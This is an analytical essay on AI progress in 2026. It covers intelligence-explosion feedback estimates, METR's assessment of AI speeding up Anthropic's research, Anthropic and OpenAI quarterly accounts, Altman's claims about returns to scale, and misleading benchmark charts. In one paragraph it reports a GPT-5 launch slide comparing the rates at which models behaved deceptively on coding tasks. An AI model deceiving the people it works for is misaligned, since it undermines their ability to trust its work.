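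The predicted slowdown has not happened so far. The time horizon was still doubling about every four months between February and September. A slowdown in 2027 is still possible, but the reasoning behind the forecast missed something, perhaps that companies had found RL methods that gain more from each unit of compute, or that AI systems had started to speed up research.

### When research by AI speeds itself up

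The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this repeated process recursive self-improvement, even when people still do nearly all the work. For diminishing returns, it matters whether the process speeds up or slows down.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider a company whose AI systems can do all its research while its stock of chips stays fixed. Better software lets the company run more and better AI researchers on the same chips, which speeds up research. But the easy discoveries come first, so each further improvement takes more work.

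They express the balance as a number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1.5, doubling all the research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^1.5, or about 2.8. If r is 0.5, it multiplies efficiency by only about 1.4.

With fixed hardware, the number of AI researchers a company can run is proportional to the efficiency of its software. Research effort therefore accumulates faster as efficiency rises, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^((1 − r)/r) times as long as the one before. The table applies this formula to a company that needs four months for the first doubling.

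| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 months | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 4 months | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 4 months | 5.4 | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 months | 8 | 16 | 32 |

Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. At 1.5, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into about 19 months, so something outside the formula would have to end the growth. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. Below 1, software keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

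Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson measured effort by the number of human researchers and found that efficiency was probably growing faster, which puts r above 1. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as effort. If efficiency triples every year and the number of researchers doubles, r is log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6. But if experiments matter as much as researchers, and compute for experiments grows fivefold a year, effort grows by the square root of 2 × 5, or about 3.2-fold, and r falls to 0.95. With the number of chips fixed, the feedback is weaker still because only the labour half of effort can grow, so the value to compare with the threshold of 1 is half of 0.95, or 0.48.

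Eth and Davidson discuss this obstacle and another, the months it takes to train each new model. They think a company could work around both, because better methods have also made experiments and training runs cheaper. Phil Trammell raises a different problem in a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A company with millions of virtual researchers would have to divide a project among them, coordinate them and combine their results, so doubling their number might add far less than double the effort. In an article on the same list, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill warn that the data and assumptions in this debate are shakier than most people realise, and call for experiments.

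### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that AI's self-improvement loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam still expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, but no sudden jump to superintelligence. Naam bases this view on the gap between benchmarks and real research, sharply diminishing returns, and the exponentially growing resources that companies need to maintain their pace. Naam suggests that better AI may be necessary just to keep progress from slowing.

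Companies have hired more researchers and given them more compute every year, while algorithmic efficiency has improved by about threefold a year. If new ideas had stayed as easy to find, the growing effort should have sped up this improvement, so the steady rate suggests that ideas are getting harder to find. This rate doesn't settle whether r is above or below 1, because efficiency can grow steadily at either value as long as people keep adding effort.

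Naam also argued that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. Naam acknowledged that this could be wrong, noting that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that better data were needed. Six weeks later, METR published evidence from inside Anthropic that weakens Naam's argument.

Nathan Lambert had made a milder version of the argument in March, in *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026). Lambert accepts that AI is making AI research much easier but denies that this leads to a sudden takeoff. Lambert expected a year or more of rapid progress, but found it unclear what models would master in 2026 beyond programming and operating a computer. The mathematical proofs of the autumn came sooner than that remark suggested, though they are not evidence of a takeoff.

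### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small METR team examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company gave the team benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and staffing data, and METR interviewed about 15 employees. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The benchmark evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) report how much the estimate changes with the analysis.

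| Analysis | Pace after October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9× (interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how difficult the tasks are | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| With models from other companies included | 1.4× |

The interval in the main analysis covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR said that most alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the index alone could support almost any answer from no change to a tripling. Other evidence persuaded the team, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, in its words, "much more than would be ideal".

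In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet twofold. In the private version, the central estimate was just under twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold in July. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

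METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It subjectively estimates that AI help accounts for roughly 80% of the present acceleration, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. By that estimate, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. The result surprised METR's team, according to Mowshowitz, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

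Data from other companies point the same way but are less direct. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's developers merged code requiring very high effort on about 8% of working days in spring 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, based on ratings by the company's own models.

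### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra reasons that growth in training compute has not sped up, so the whole gain has to come from methods, which must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Better methods need both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments grows only at its old rate, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a speed-up of 2 to 3 times, which requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the present figure at about 10 times.

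The growth rates in the table of effective compute give a slightly higher answer. Effective compute grows by 1.19 factors of ten a year. To double that rate while compute still supplies 0.72, methods would have to supply 1.67 instead of 0.48, which is 3.5 times as much, and the square of 3.5 is about 12.

Anthropic's staff gave the same number in informal Slack polls, estimating on average that the company's best internal model made them 12 times faster. The match may be a coincidence. METR treats these polls as very loose evidence, and its own trial with open-source developers showed that people can badly misjudge such gains.

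Labour explains much less of Anthropic's acceleration if the company also gave its researchers more compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the amount used for experiments. A company whose researchers produce many more ideas has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration. Applied to METR's 80%, this gives 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. Whether AI should also get credit for the extra compute is partly a matter of definition, but the source of the gain matters a great deal for the feedback loop, because a company with a fixed number of chips could not add compute.

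Since METR's report appeared, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2024) has offered a rival explanation in a running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. In this account, the industry's acceleration in 2024 was an acceleration at OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models first. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their progress also became about twice as fast. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's change could be the benefit of large-scale RL arriving a year later than at OpenAI.

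METR's estimate is lower, at 1.4, when it includes other companies' models, which fits this explanation. So does its remark that a slow stretch before late 2025 may exaggerate Anthropic's later speed-up. A late benefit from RL should raise the pace once to a new steady level, whereas help from AI should keep raising it as models improve and should show up at OpenAI too. After the newest unreleased models, METR considered a lasting change in pace more plausible than a one-off jump, but a lasting change is compatible with both explanations.

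### What the acceleration implies for r

A twofold speed-up suggests that full automation of AI research is closer, but it doesn't show that progress would then keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, assesses each link in the feedback loop separately and concludes that better models add much more research labour than expected. The link from labour to total research effort looks somewhat stronger, because a doubled pace without faster growth in compute rules out the strictest claims that compute is a bottleneck, though it could still become one later. The link from effort back to better models looks only slightly stronger. Davidson finds the evidence for an intelligence explosion real but not overwhelming, and adds that full automation would make progress two to three times faster even without the feedback loop.

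Another objection is that r estimated from the past would be too high, because some methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each token, saves 10% in a run of 10^20 operations but makes a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. A company that discovers the design and then trains ever larger models will credit it with the fourfold gain, but a company with a fixed number of chips would never see most of it.

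Davidson agrees with the objection but thinks the error is small. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, the usual calculation gives a gain of 3.3 times. To measure the gain, the company should instead train a smaller model with the new methods and 10^25 operations, as in 2025. If the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match this smaller model, the gain is 2.5 times.

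The formula for r uses logarithms, and the logarithm of the corrected gain is about a quarter smaller. An r of 1.5 would fall to 1.1, still above the threshold, while an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, below it. Davidson guesses that companies probably measure their gains every few months. Compute grows only about 1.5-fold in three months, so the error would be smaller than in this example. Davidson asks companies to publish both calculations, since only they can train their new methods at last year's scale.

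## What company revenue and profit figures show

Companies can keep multiplying their compute only as long as customers or investors pay for it. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both gave investors their third-quarter accounts. Revenue was growing very fast at both companies, but other figures in the accounts followed different trends. Commentators often quote one figure as if it described the rest.

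### Revenue, run rate and two kinds of profit

Revenue is what a company earns from customers over a period. Run-rate revenue is the revenue from a recent period, often one month, scaled up to a full year. Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, such as compute and salaries. Net profit also accounts for interest, taxes and changes in the value of the company's financial contracts. Many companies publish an adjusted operating profit, which leaves out some costs, usually including pay in shares.

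The table shows two quarters of results for an invented company, in millions of dollars. Its sales grow quickly during the first quarter and then stop growing. It has also borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares. The notes gain value when the company does, and the company has to count any rise in their value as a loss.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
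|---|---|---|
| Monthly sales | 20, 30, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Revenue | 100 | 150 |
| Run-rate revenue (last month × 12) | 600 | 600 |
| Operating costs | 110 | 165 |
| Operating result | −10 | −15 |
| Effect of the notes | −80 | +40 |
| Net result | −90 | +25 |

In the second quarter, revenue rose by half, the run rate stayed flat and the operating loss widened. The company still went from a large net loss to a net profit because investors lowered their valuation of it.

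According to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026), Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription fees. This gave about $81 billion on 31 October, while four times third-quarter revenue is $68 billion. Actual revenue in the 12 months to September was lower, at roughly $35 billion to $38 billion, because sales were much smaller at the start of that period. All of these figures are correct, and Anthropic cautions that the run rate is neither accounting revenue nor a forecast.

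### Anthropic's slower third quarter

A company must file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the American public. Anthropic filed one on 26 October and added its third-quarter results on 2 November in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Rijo (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion, up from $1.382 billion a year earlier, in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

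Anthropic's revenue was $16,286 million in the first half of 2026 and $11,555 million in the second quarter, which leaves $4,731 million for the first quarter. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) gives the same first-quarter figure. For 2025, Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* puts second-quarter revenue at $787 million. The first-quarter figure comes from subtracting that amount from the first-half total of $1.16 billion in Rijo's *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (2026).

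| Quarter | Revenue | Added since the previous quarter | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.37 billion | | |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | $0.41 billion | 111% |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | $0.60 billion | 76% |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | $3.35 billion in two quarters | 85% a quarter on average |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | $6.82 billion | 144% |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | $5.40 billion | 47% |

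The growth rate fell from 144% to 47%, which is compatible with many curves, including a straight line. The fall in the amount added, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion, is more striking because it would occur on an S-curve past its inflection point but not with straight-line or exponential growth.

One smaller increase is still very little evidence of an S-curve. Over the year to September, revenue grew by an average of 87% a quarter. If it had grown at that rate every quarter, revenue in the second quarter of 2026 would have been $9.1 billion. Actual revenue was more than 25% higher, so third-quarter growth looks slow partly because the second quarter was unusually strong.

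A logistic curve, or S-curve, has three constants, so only one passes exactly through the three quarters of 2026, when growth slowed. It levels off at about $19.5 billion a quarter, or $78 billion a year. But it puts revenue in the third quarter of 2025 at $0.3 billion, less than a fourth of the real figure, and October's run rate of $81 billion was already above its ceiling. An S-curve with a higher ceiling could still be right, though three quarters of data aren't enough to identify it.

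Monthly figures are even more erratic. *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports a run rate of $47 billion in May. It was more than $65 billion in July, and Ehsan calculates that it was about $71 billion at the end of September. The run rate rose by more than a third between May and July, by less than a tenth over the next two months, and by 14% in October alone.

October's run rate of $81 billion means sales of about $6.75 billion a month. If sales stayed at that level in November and December, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $20.3 billion, $3.3 billion more than in the third quarter, and the slowdown would continue. If sales kept growing 14% a month, revenue would be about $23.2 billion. The amount added would then rise again, to $6.3 billion, and the apparent inflection point would disappear. If sales grew about 10% a month, the increase would match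 the third quarter's.

Anthropic attributes the smaller increase partly to lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts, which took about $600 million off the growth in revenue between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Adding this back brings the increase to $6.0 billion, which is still below the second quarter's. Anthropic has also said that customers it had flagged accounted for 5% to 7% of revenue, and that tighter enforcement may slow growth. It warns investors that growth in the run rate will slow, possibly sharply. Such warnings are usual in a document of this kind, but growth of 144% a quarter could not have lasted, because another year of it would have brought quarterly revenue to about $410 billion.

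### Anthropic's operating loss, net loss and commitments

Anthropic went from an operating loss to a profit and back to a loss in the first three quarters of 2026. It lost $693 million in the first half but made $974 million in the second quarter, so it must have lost about $1.67 billion in the first quarter. In the third quarter it lost $567 million. Extending a straight line through the first two quarters would have given a third-quarter profit of $3.6 billion.

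Operating costs rose 66%, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, while revenue rose 47%. Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion spent on compute under short-term contracts, which cost far more than its multi-year ones, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches employees' donations. Excluding share-based pay and the donation charges, it had an adjusted operating profit of $2.46 billion, slightly more than in the second quarter. As a share of revenue, that profit fell from 19% to 15%.

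If Anthropic can replace expensive compute with long-term contracts, part of this fall is temporary. But its use of expensive compute means that demand from customers and its own research had outgrown the capacity it had secured in advance, so it had to choose between turning work away and paying more for compute.

The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that $21.9 billion of it came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar contracts, mostly because Anthropic had become more valuable. That rise in value can also appear as profit in another company's accounts. Amazon owns a large stake in Anthropic, and its second-quarter net income included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly from that stake. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses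 continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's net loss over nine months was $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, and that the accounting adjustment made up $94 billion of the loss. Anthropic did not spend that $94 billion, but it still lost the remaining $10 billion.

Anthropic's spending commitments are more relevant to whether growth has to continue. On 2 November they totaled $895.4 billion over two decades, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. About $214 billion of that is for arrangements that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions not yet met. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that a second amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion, with about $71 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $452 billion in all due by the end of 2030. That averages roughly $117 billion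 a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030, and about $30 billion a year after that.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. To cover those commitments alone, revenue would have to rise by about 70% and stay at that level. That increase is a small fraction of its growth in the past year. The contracts do not depend on endless exponential growth, but they leave little room for revenue to fall. Some require payment even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity. Anthropic also expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under compute arrangements that have no fixed price and are not included in the total. The companies that build the capacity have debts too, and the Bank of England warned in November that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the financial system.

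### OpenAI's growth picked up again

OpenAI's revenue followed the opposite pattern, growing 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, then almost 50% in the third, to $10 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The 18% implies first-quarter revenue of about $5.7 billion, so the amount added each quarter rose from about $1.0 billion to $3.3 billion. An S-curve fitted to OpenAI's sales in the summer would have been wrong within three months. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the rebound to demand for newer models and enterprise products.

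Customers can also move between the two companies, so a slowdown at one doesn't necessarily mean the market is slowing. Their combined revenue was about $10.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $18.3 billion in the second and $27.0 billion in the third. Quarterly growth slowed from 75% to 48%, but the amount added rose from $7.8 billion to $8.7 billion, so the combined figures don't show the main sign of an inflection point that appears in Anthropic's own figures.

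This sum is approximate because the companies count sales through partners differently. Anthropic counts the full value of sales made by cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. If a cloud company sells $100 of AI service and keeps $20, revenue is $100 with a $20 cost under Anthropic's method, and $80 under the other. The profit is the same. Comparing the companies' growth rates is therefore safer than comparing their revenues, as long as the share sold through partners stays about the same.

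Whether OpenAI's losses are growing also depends on the measure. Its adjusted operating loss widened from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, but fell from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue. These figures exclude pay in shares, which came to another $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site.

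Adding OpenAI's loss to its revenue gives adjusted costs of $16.8 billion in the second quarter and $20.9 billion in the third, a rise of 24%. If costs kept growing at that rate and revenue kept growing at its third-quarter rate of 49%, OpenAI would break even on this measure after about four more quarters. If revenue growth fell back to the second quarter's 18% and costs kept growing 24% a quarter, the company would never break even.

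According to Dina, new models, large price cuts and a bigger push into AI agents contributed to the rebound. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the enterprise business had doubled in the quarter and now brings in more than half of revenue. If both of his figures refer to quarterly revenue, enterprise customers account for at least three-quarters of the $3.3 billion increase.

In October, OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue, or run rate, for September was $50 billion. The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) reports that the company had previously indicated $70 billion. The quarterly revenue of $10 billion reported a month later fits the lower figure. That is equivalent to $40 billion a year, and a fast-growing company would have a somewhat higher rate by the last month of the quarter.

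### How a technology spreads

Sales of a new technology can rise steeply because it is getting better or because more people are adopting it. The sociologist Everett Rogers described the second process in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). A few enthusiasts adopt a technology first, others copy them once they see results, and holdouts follow much later. The share of people who have adopted it follows an S-curve over time.

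A simple formula gives the same shape. If people adopt after contact with someone who already has, the share of adopters F increases each year by k × F × (1 − F), where k measures how fast the habit spreads. With k = 0.5, the share rises by about 9 percentage points a year when a quarter of people have adopted, 12.5 points when half have, and about 9 points when three-quarters have. Growth slows because few people are left to persuade, even if the technology keeps improving.

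A quarter of US businesses use AI, and use is rising gradually, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). If every business eventually adopts AI, the inflection point is at one half, well above the current share. If only 40% of businesses ever have a use for it, the inflection point was at 20% and adoption is already slowing. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms already use AI, so the ceiling is probably higher than 40% in at least some industries.

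Adoption by new businesses can't explain much of the revenue growth. Even if the share of businesses using AI rose from a quarter to 100%, the number of customers would only quadruple, while Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year. Most of the increase must have come from customers who spend much more than before or who moved from another supplier. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which by the usual definition means that customers from a year ago now pay about nine times as much in total. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from just over 950 to more than 11,900.

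Spending per customer depends on how many staff use AI, how many tokens each of them uses and the price per token. Suppose that in one year 20% more businesses use AI, each gives it to 50% more staff, each user consumes ten times as many tokens and the price per token halves. Revenue then rises 1.2 × 1.5 × 10 × 0.5 = 9 times, although a survey would record only a small change in the share of businesses using AI. AI agents could have an effect like this because they use far more compute than chatbots. Usage fees brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so its sales respond directly to how much work customers give its models.

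AI use among workers is also widespread but mostly light. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of US employees said they use AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they use it every day, which is less than a third of users. Use could grow a lot without any new users, though some occasional users may have little work that AI can help with.

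McKinsey's survey gives the most reason for scepticism. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit. That share had not grown, although sales of AI rose many times over in the same period. If customers were getting rapidly more value for their money, more of them should have reported an effect on profit.

Most of the possible explanations for this figure are compatible with large benefits. The survey counts companies that report any effect, so a company whose gain rose from 1% of profit to 5% would leave the 37% unchanged. Companies that have not yet reorganised their work pay for the tools without saving much. And if every firm in an industry cuts its costs with AI, competition can lower prices until customers get most of the gain and profits return to their earlier level. The result is still hard to reconcile with the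 idea that AI was quickly transforming the typical company by mid-2026. It is weaker evidence about the heaviest users, a small number of whom supply much of AI companies' revenue. About 250 customers paid Anthropic at least $10 million each over 12 months.

### A model in which profit peaks

The case that AI profits will hit diminishing returns can be put in one equation. Suppose that customers pay in proportion to a model's ability, and that ability is logarithmic in the money spent on training. If C is the training cost, then

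revenue = a × ln(C), and profit = a × ln(C) − C,

where the constant a stands for the size of the market. The next dollar of training brings in a/C dollars of revenue. While C is smaller than a, this is more than a dollar and the company should spend more. Once C is larger than a, it is less than a dollar and each further dollar loses money. Profit therefore peaks at C = a. The table uses a = 10, with all amounts in billions of dollars.

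| Training cost | Revenue | Profit | Revenue from the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.0 | $10.00 |
| 5 | 16.1 | 11.1 | $2.00 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 13.0 | $1.00 |
| 20 | 30.0 | 10.0 | $0.50 |
| 40 | 36.9 | −3.1 | $0.25 |

Each doubling of the training cost adds $6.9 billion of revenue. Going from $5 billion to $10 billion raises profit because it costs only $5 billion more. Going from $10 billion to $20 billion costs $10 billion more for the same gain, so profit falls even though the model is better and revenue is higher. At about $36 billion, the training cost equals the revenue, leaving no profit.

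The most profitable training budget grows with the market. When a doubles to 20, that budget also doubles, to $20 billion, and the maximum profit roughly triples, from $13.0 billion to $39.9 billion. A company whose market doubles every year should therefore double its training budget every year, even though each AI model has logarithmic returns. If a stays at 10 and the price of compute halves, the best plan in this model is to spend the same $10 billion on twice as much compute, which adds $6.9 billion to both revenue and profit.

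The formula also leaves out the cost of serving customers. If half of revenue goes on the compute that answers customers' requests, the most profitable training budget halves to $5 billion. Competition, however, may push training budgets up. A company that stops at the most profitable budget while a rival keeps spending could lose its customers to a better model, so each company may have good reason to spend more than that, leaving the whole industry with less profit.

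The 2026 accounts rule out the simplest version of the model, in which the market stays the same size. In that version, revenue could grow 12-fold only if the logarithm of the training cost also grew 12-fold, which would turn a $10 billion budget into $10^12 billion. Either the market grew enormously or the amount customers will pay rises much faster with ability than the formula assumes.

The costs fit the pessimistic case better, because neither company's growth between the second and third quarters brought in much more than it cost. For each extra dollar of revenue, OpenAI's adjusted costs rose by about $1.24 and Anthropic's by about $0.95. Both figures combine training with serving, salaries and sales, so they don't measure the return to training alone, and the two companies adjust their costs differently. A company also pays for its next model before that model earns anything, so fast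 growth in spending makes current accounts look worse than the eventual return.

### Altman's "Three Observations"

Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which depends on continued investment in AI. In "Three Observations", a blog post of February 2025, he wrote that the intelligence of an AI model "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". He added that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, which leads to much more use, and that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". Despite the logarithmic returns, Altman concluded that there was no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future.

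The strength of this argument depends on how steeply value rises with ability. Suppose each tenfold increase in resources adds one step of ability. If value triples with every step, it grows exponentially with ability but still falls further behind cost each time. To keep up, value has to rise tenfold per step. In the last column of the table below, value is multiplied by 2, then 4, then 8 and so on, which is one form of super-exponential growth.

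| Ability step | Resources | Value that triples each step | Value that grows super-exponentially |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 100 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 27 | 64 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 81 | 1,024 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 243 | 32,768 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 729 | 2,097,152 |

Super-exponential value eventually overtakes any cost that grows tenfold per step, but in this example only at the sixth step. Until then, costs would be well above returns, and the accounts would look similar whether or not Altman's third observation is true. A company that ran out of money at step four could therefore go bankrupt even if the observation is true. Falling compute prices would make value overtake cost sooner.

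Anthropic's past year is the best evidence for Altman's claim. Its revenue rose twelvefold, while Epoch AI estimates that the company's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. If only the amount of compute had changed, value would be rising with roughly the 1.8th power of resources, much faster than logarithmically. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also credit new models for much of their growth, as one would expect if customers pay for ability. But customers were also discovering the product and some were switching suppliers, and the accounts don't separate these effects from the value of a better model. Between the second and third quarters, however, Anthropic's costs grew faster than its revenue.

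Prices give less support to Altman's view, at least where the companies' shareholders are concerned. Anthropic lowered prices as it introduced new model versions, and OpenAI cut prices aggressively. A company could ordinarily charge more for a better model that was worth many times more to customers, unless a competitor was close behind. The cuts did increase use, which fits Altman's second observation.

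Altman's claim also concerns value to society, and a company's revenue is only the part of that value it charges for. A user who pays $20 for work worth $1,000 keeps the other $980. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis may be worth a great deal without having a buyer. Value could therefore grow as Altman describes while developers' profits behave as the simple model predicts, if competition passes most of the gains on to customers. McKinsey's flat 37% suggests that by the summer of 2026 most companies had not yet kept a noticeable share of the gains.

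## How marketing charts exaggerate growth

Most people see AI's growth on launch slides or in shared charts rather than in securities filings, and they notice the height of the bars before they read any numbers. *Misinformed by Visualization* (2022) lists 18 kinds of fault in misleading charts, and several of them appear in the AI launches and commentary of 2025 and 2026. Bars whose heights don't match their labels are the easiest to spot, but charts with correct numbers can exaggerate growth too.

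### Bars that do not match their numbers

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 with a livestream that included a slide comparing its models on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark made of real software problems. GPT-5 scored 74.9%, the earlier o3 69.1% and GPT-4o 30.8%. The data-visualisation site FlowingData pointed out that the bars for o3 and GPT-4o were the same height. The bar for GPT-5 without its reasoning mode, which scored 52.8%, was taller than the bar for o3.

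On a correct chart, GPT-5's bar would have been 8% taller than o3's. The slide showed o3's bar at the height for 30.8%, so if GPT-5's bar was to scale, it was 2.4 times as tall as o3's. Landymore reported in *GPT-5 Launch Demo Plagued With Catastrophically Dumb Errors* that the 52.8% bar was nearly twice as tall as o3's, which fits because 52.8 is 1.7 times 30.8.

Another slide compared how often the models behaved deceptively on coding tasks. The labels gave GPT-5 50.0% and o3 47.4%, yet GPT-5's bar was only about a third as tall as o3's. This time the mistake was in the label. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess*, OpenAI later corrected GPT-5's rate to 16.5%, which is 35% of o3's and roughly matches the bar.

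The first mistake flattered GPT-5, but the second made it look three times as deceptive as it was, so carelessness is a better explanation than a plan to mislead. Altman called it a "mega chart screwup" on X. On Reddit he said that staff had been working late and were "very tired, and human error got in the way", according to VentureBeat. He also said the accompanying blog post was accurate, but Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* reports that OpenAI edited the post to fix its charts. The original slides stayed in the video.

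### Cut-off axes and the lie factor

Edward Tufte, a statistician known for his books on chart design, measures exaggeration with the lie factor:

lie factor = percentage difference in the drawing / percentage difference in the data.

A chart drawn in proportion has a lie factor of 1. If two models score 72 and 75 and the vertical axis starts at 70, the bars are 2 and 5 units tall. The second bar is 150% taller than the first, but its score is only 4.2% higher, so the lie factor, which is the ratio of those percentages, is 36. For any two bars, the lie factor is a / (a − c), where a is the lower score and c is the value at which the axis starts.

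| Axis starts at | Bar heights | Difference in the drawing | Lie factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 and 75 | 4.2% | 1 |
| 50 | 22 and 25 | 14% | 3.3 |
| 60 | 12 and 15 | 25% | 6 |
| 70 | 2 and 5 | 150% | 36 |

The exaggeration increases as the start of the axis approaches the lower bar's value, and it increases very quickly when the two are close. If GPT-5's bar was to scale, the SWE-bench slide had a lie factor of about 17. *Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019) reproduces a Fox News chart of a rise in a tax rate with a lie factor of about 38. The second bar is six times as tall as the first, although the rate is only 1.13 times as high.

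An axis that starts at zero can also mislead. Correll and colleagues' other example is a climate chart that *National Review* posted with an axis starting at 0°F, which made the warming nearly invisible. Zero is an arbitrary point on both the Fahrenheit scale and the Epoch Capabilities Index, so lie factors are meaningless for either. When a model's test score rises from 98% to 99%, its failures halve, but its bar grows by only 1%. A chart of failure rates would show the halving, and its axis could start at zero.

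### Missing numbers and totals that cannot fall

Without numbers on the axis, nobody can tell whether a line that climbs from the bottom left of a chart to the top right shows growth from 1 million users to 2 million or from 100 million to 101 million. When OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes of its o1 charts, Ord could still work out the range, but only because the tick marks on a logarithmic axis repeat in a recognisable pattern. The tick marks on an ordinary axis don't reveal the range.

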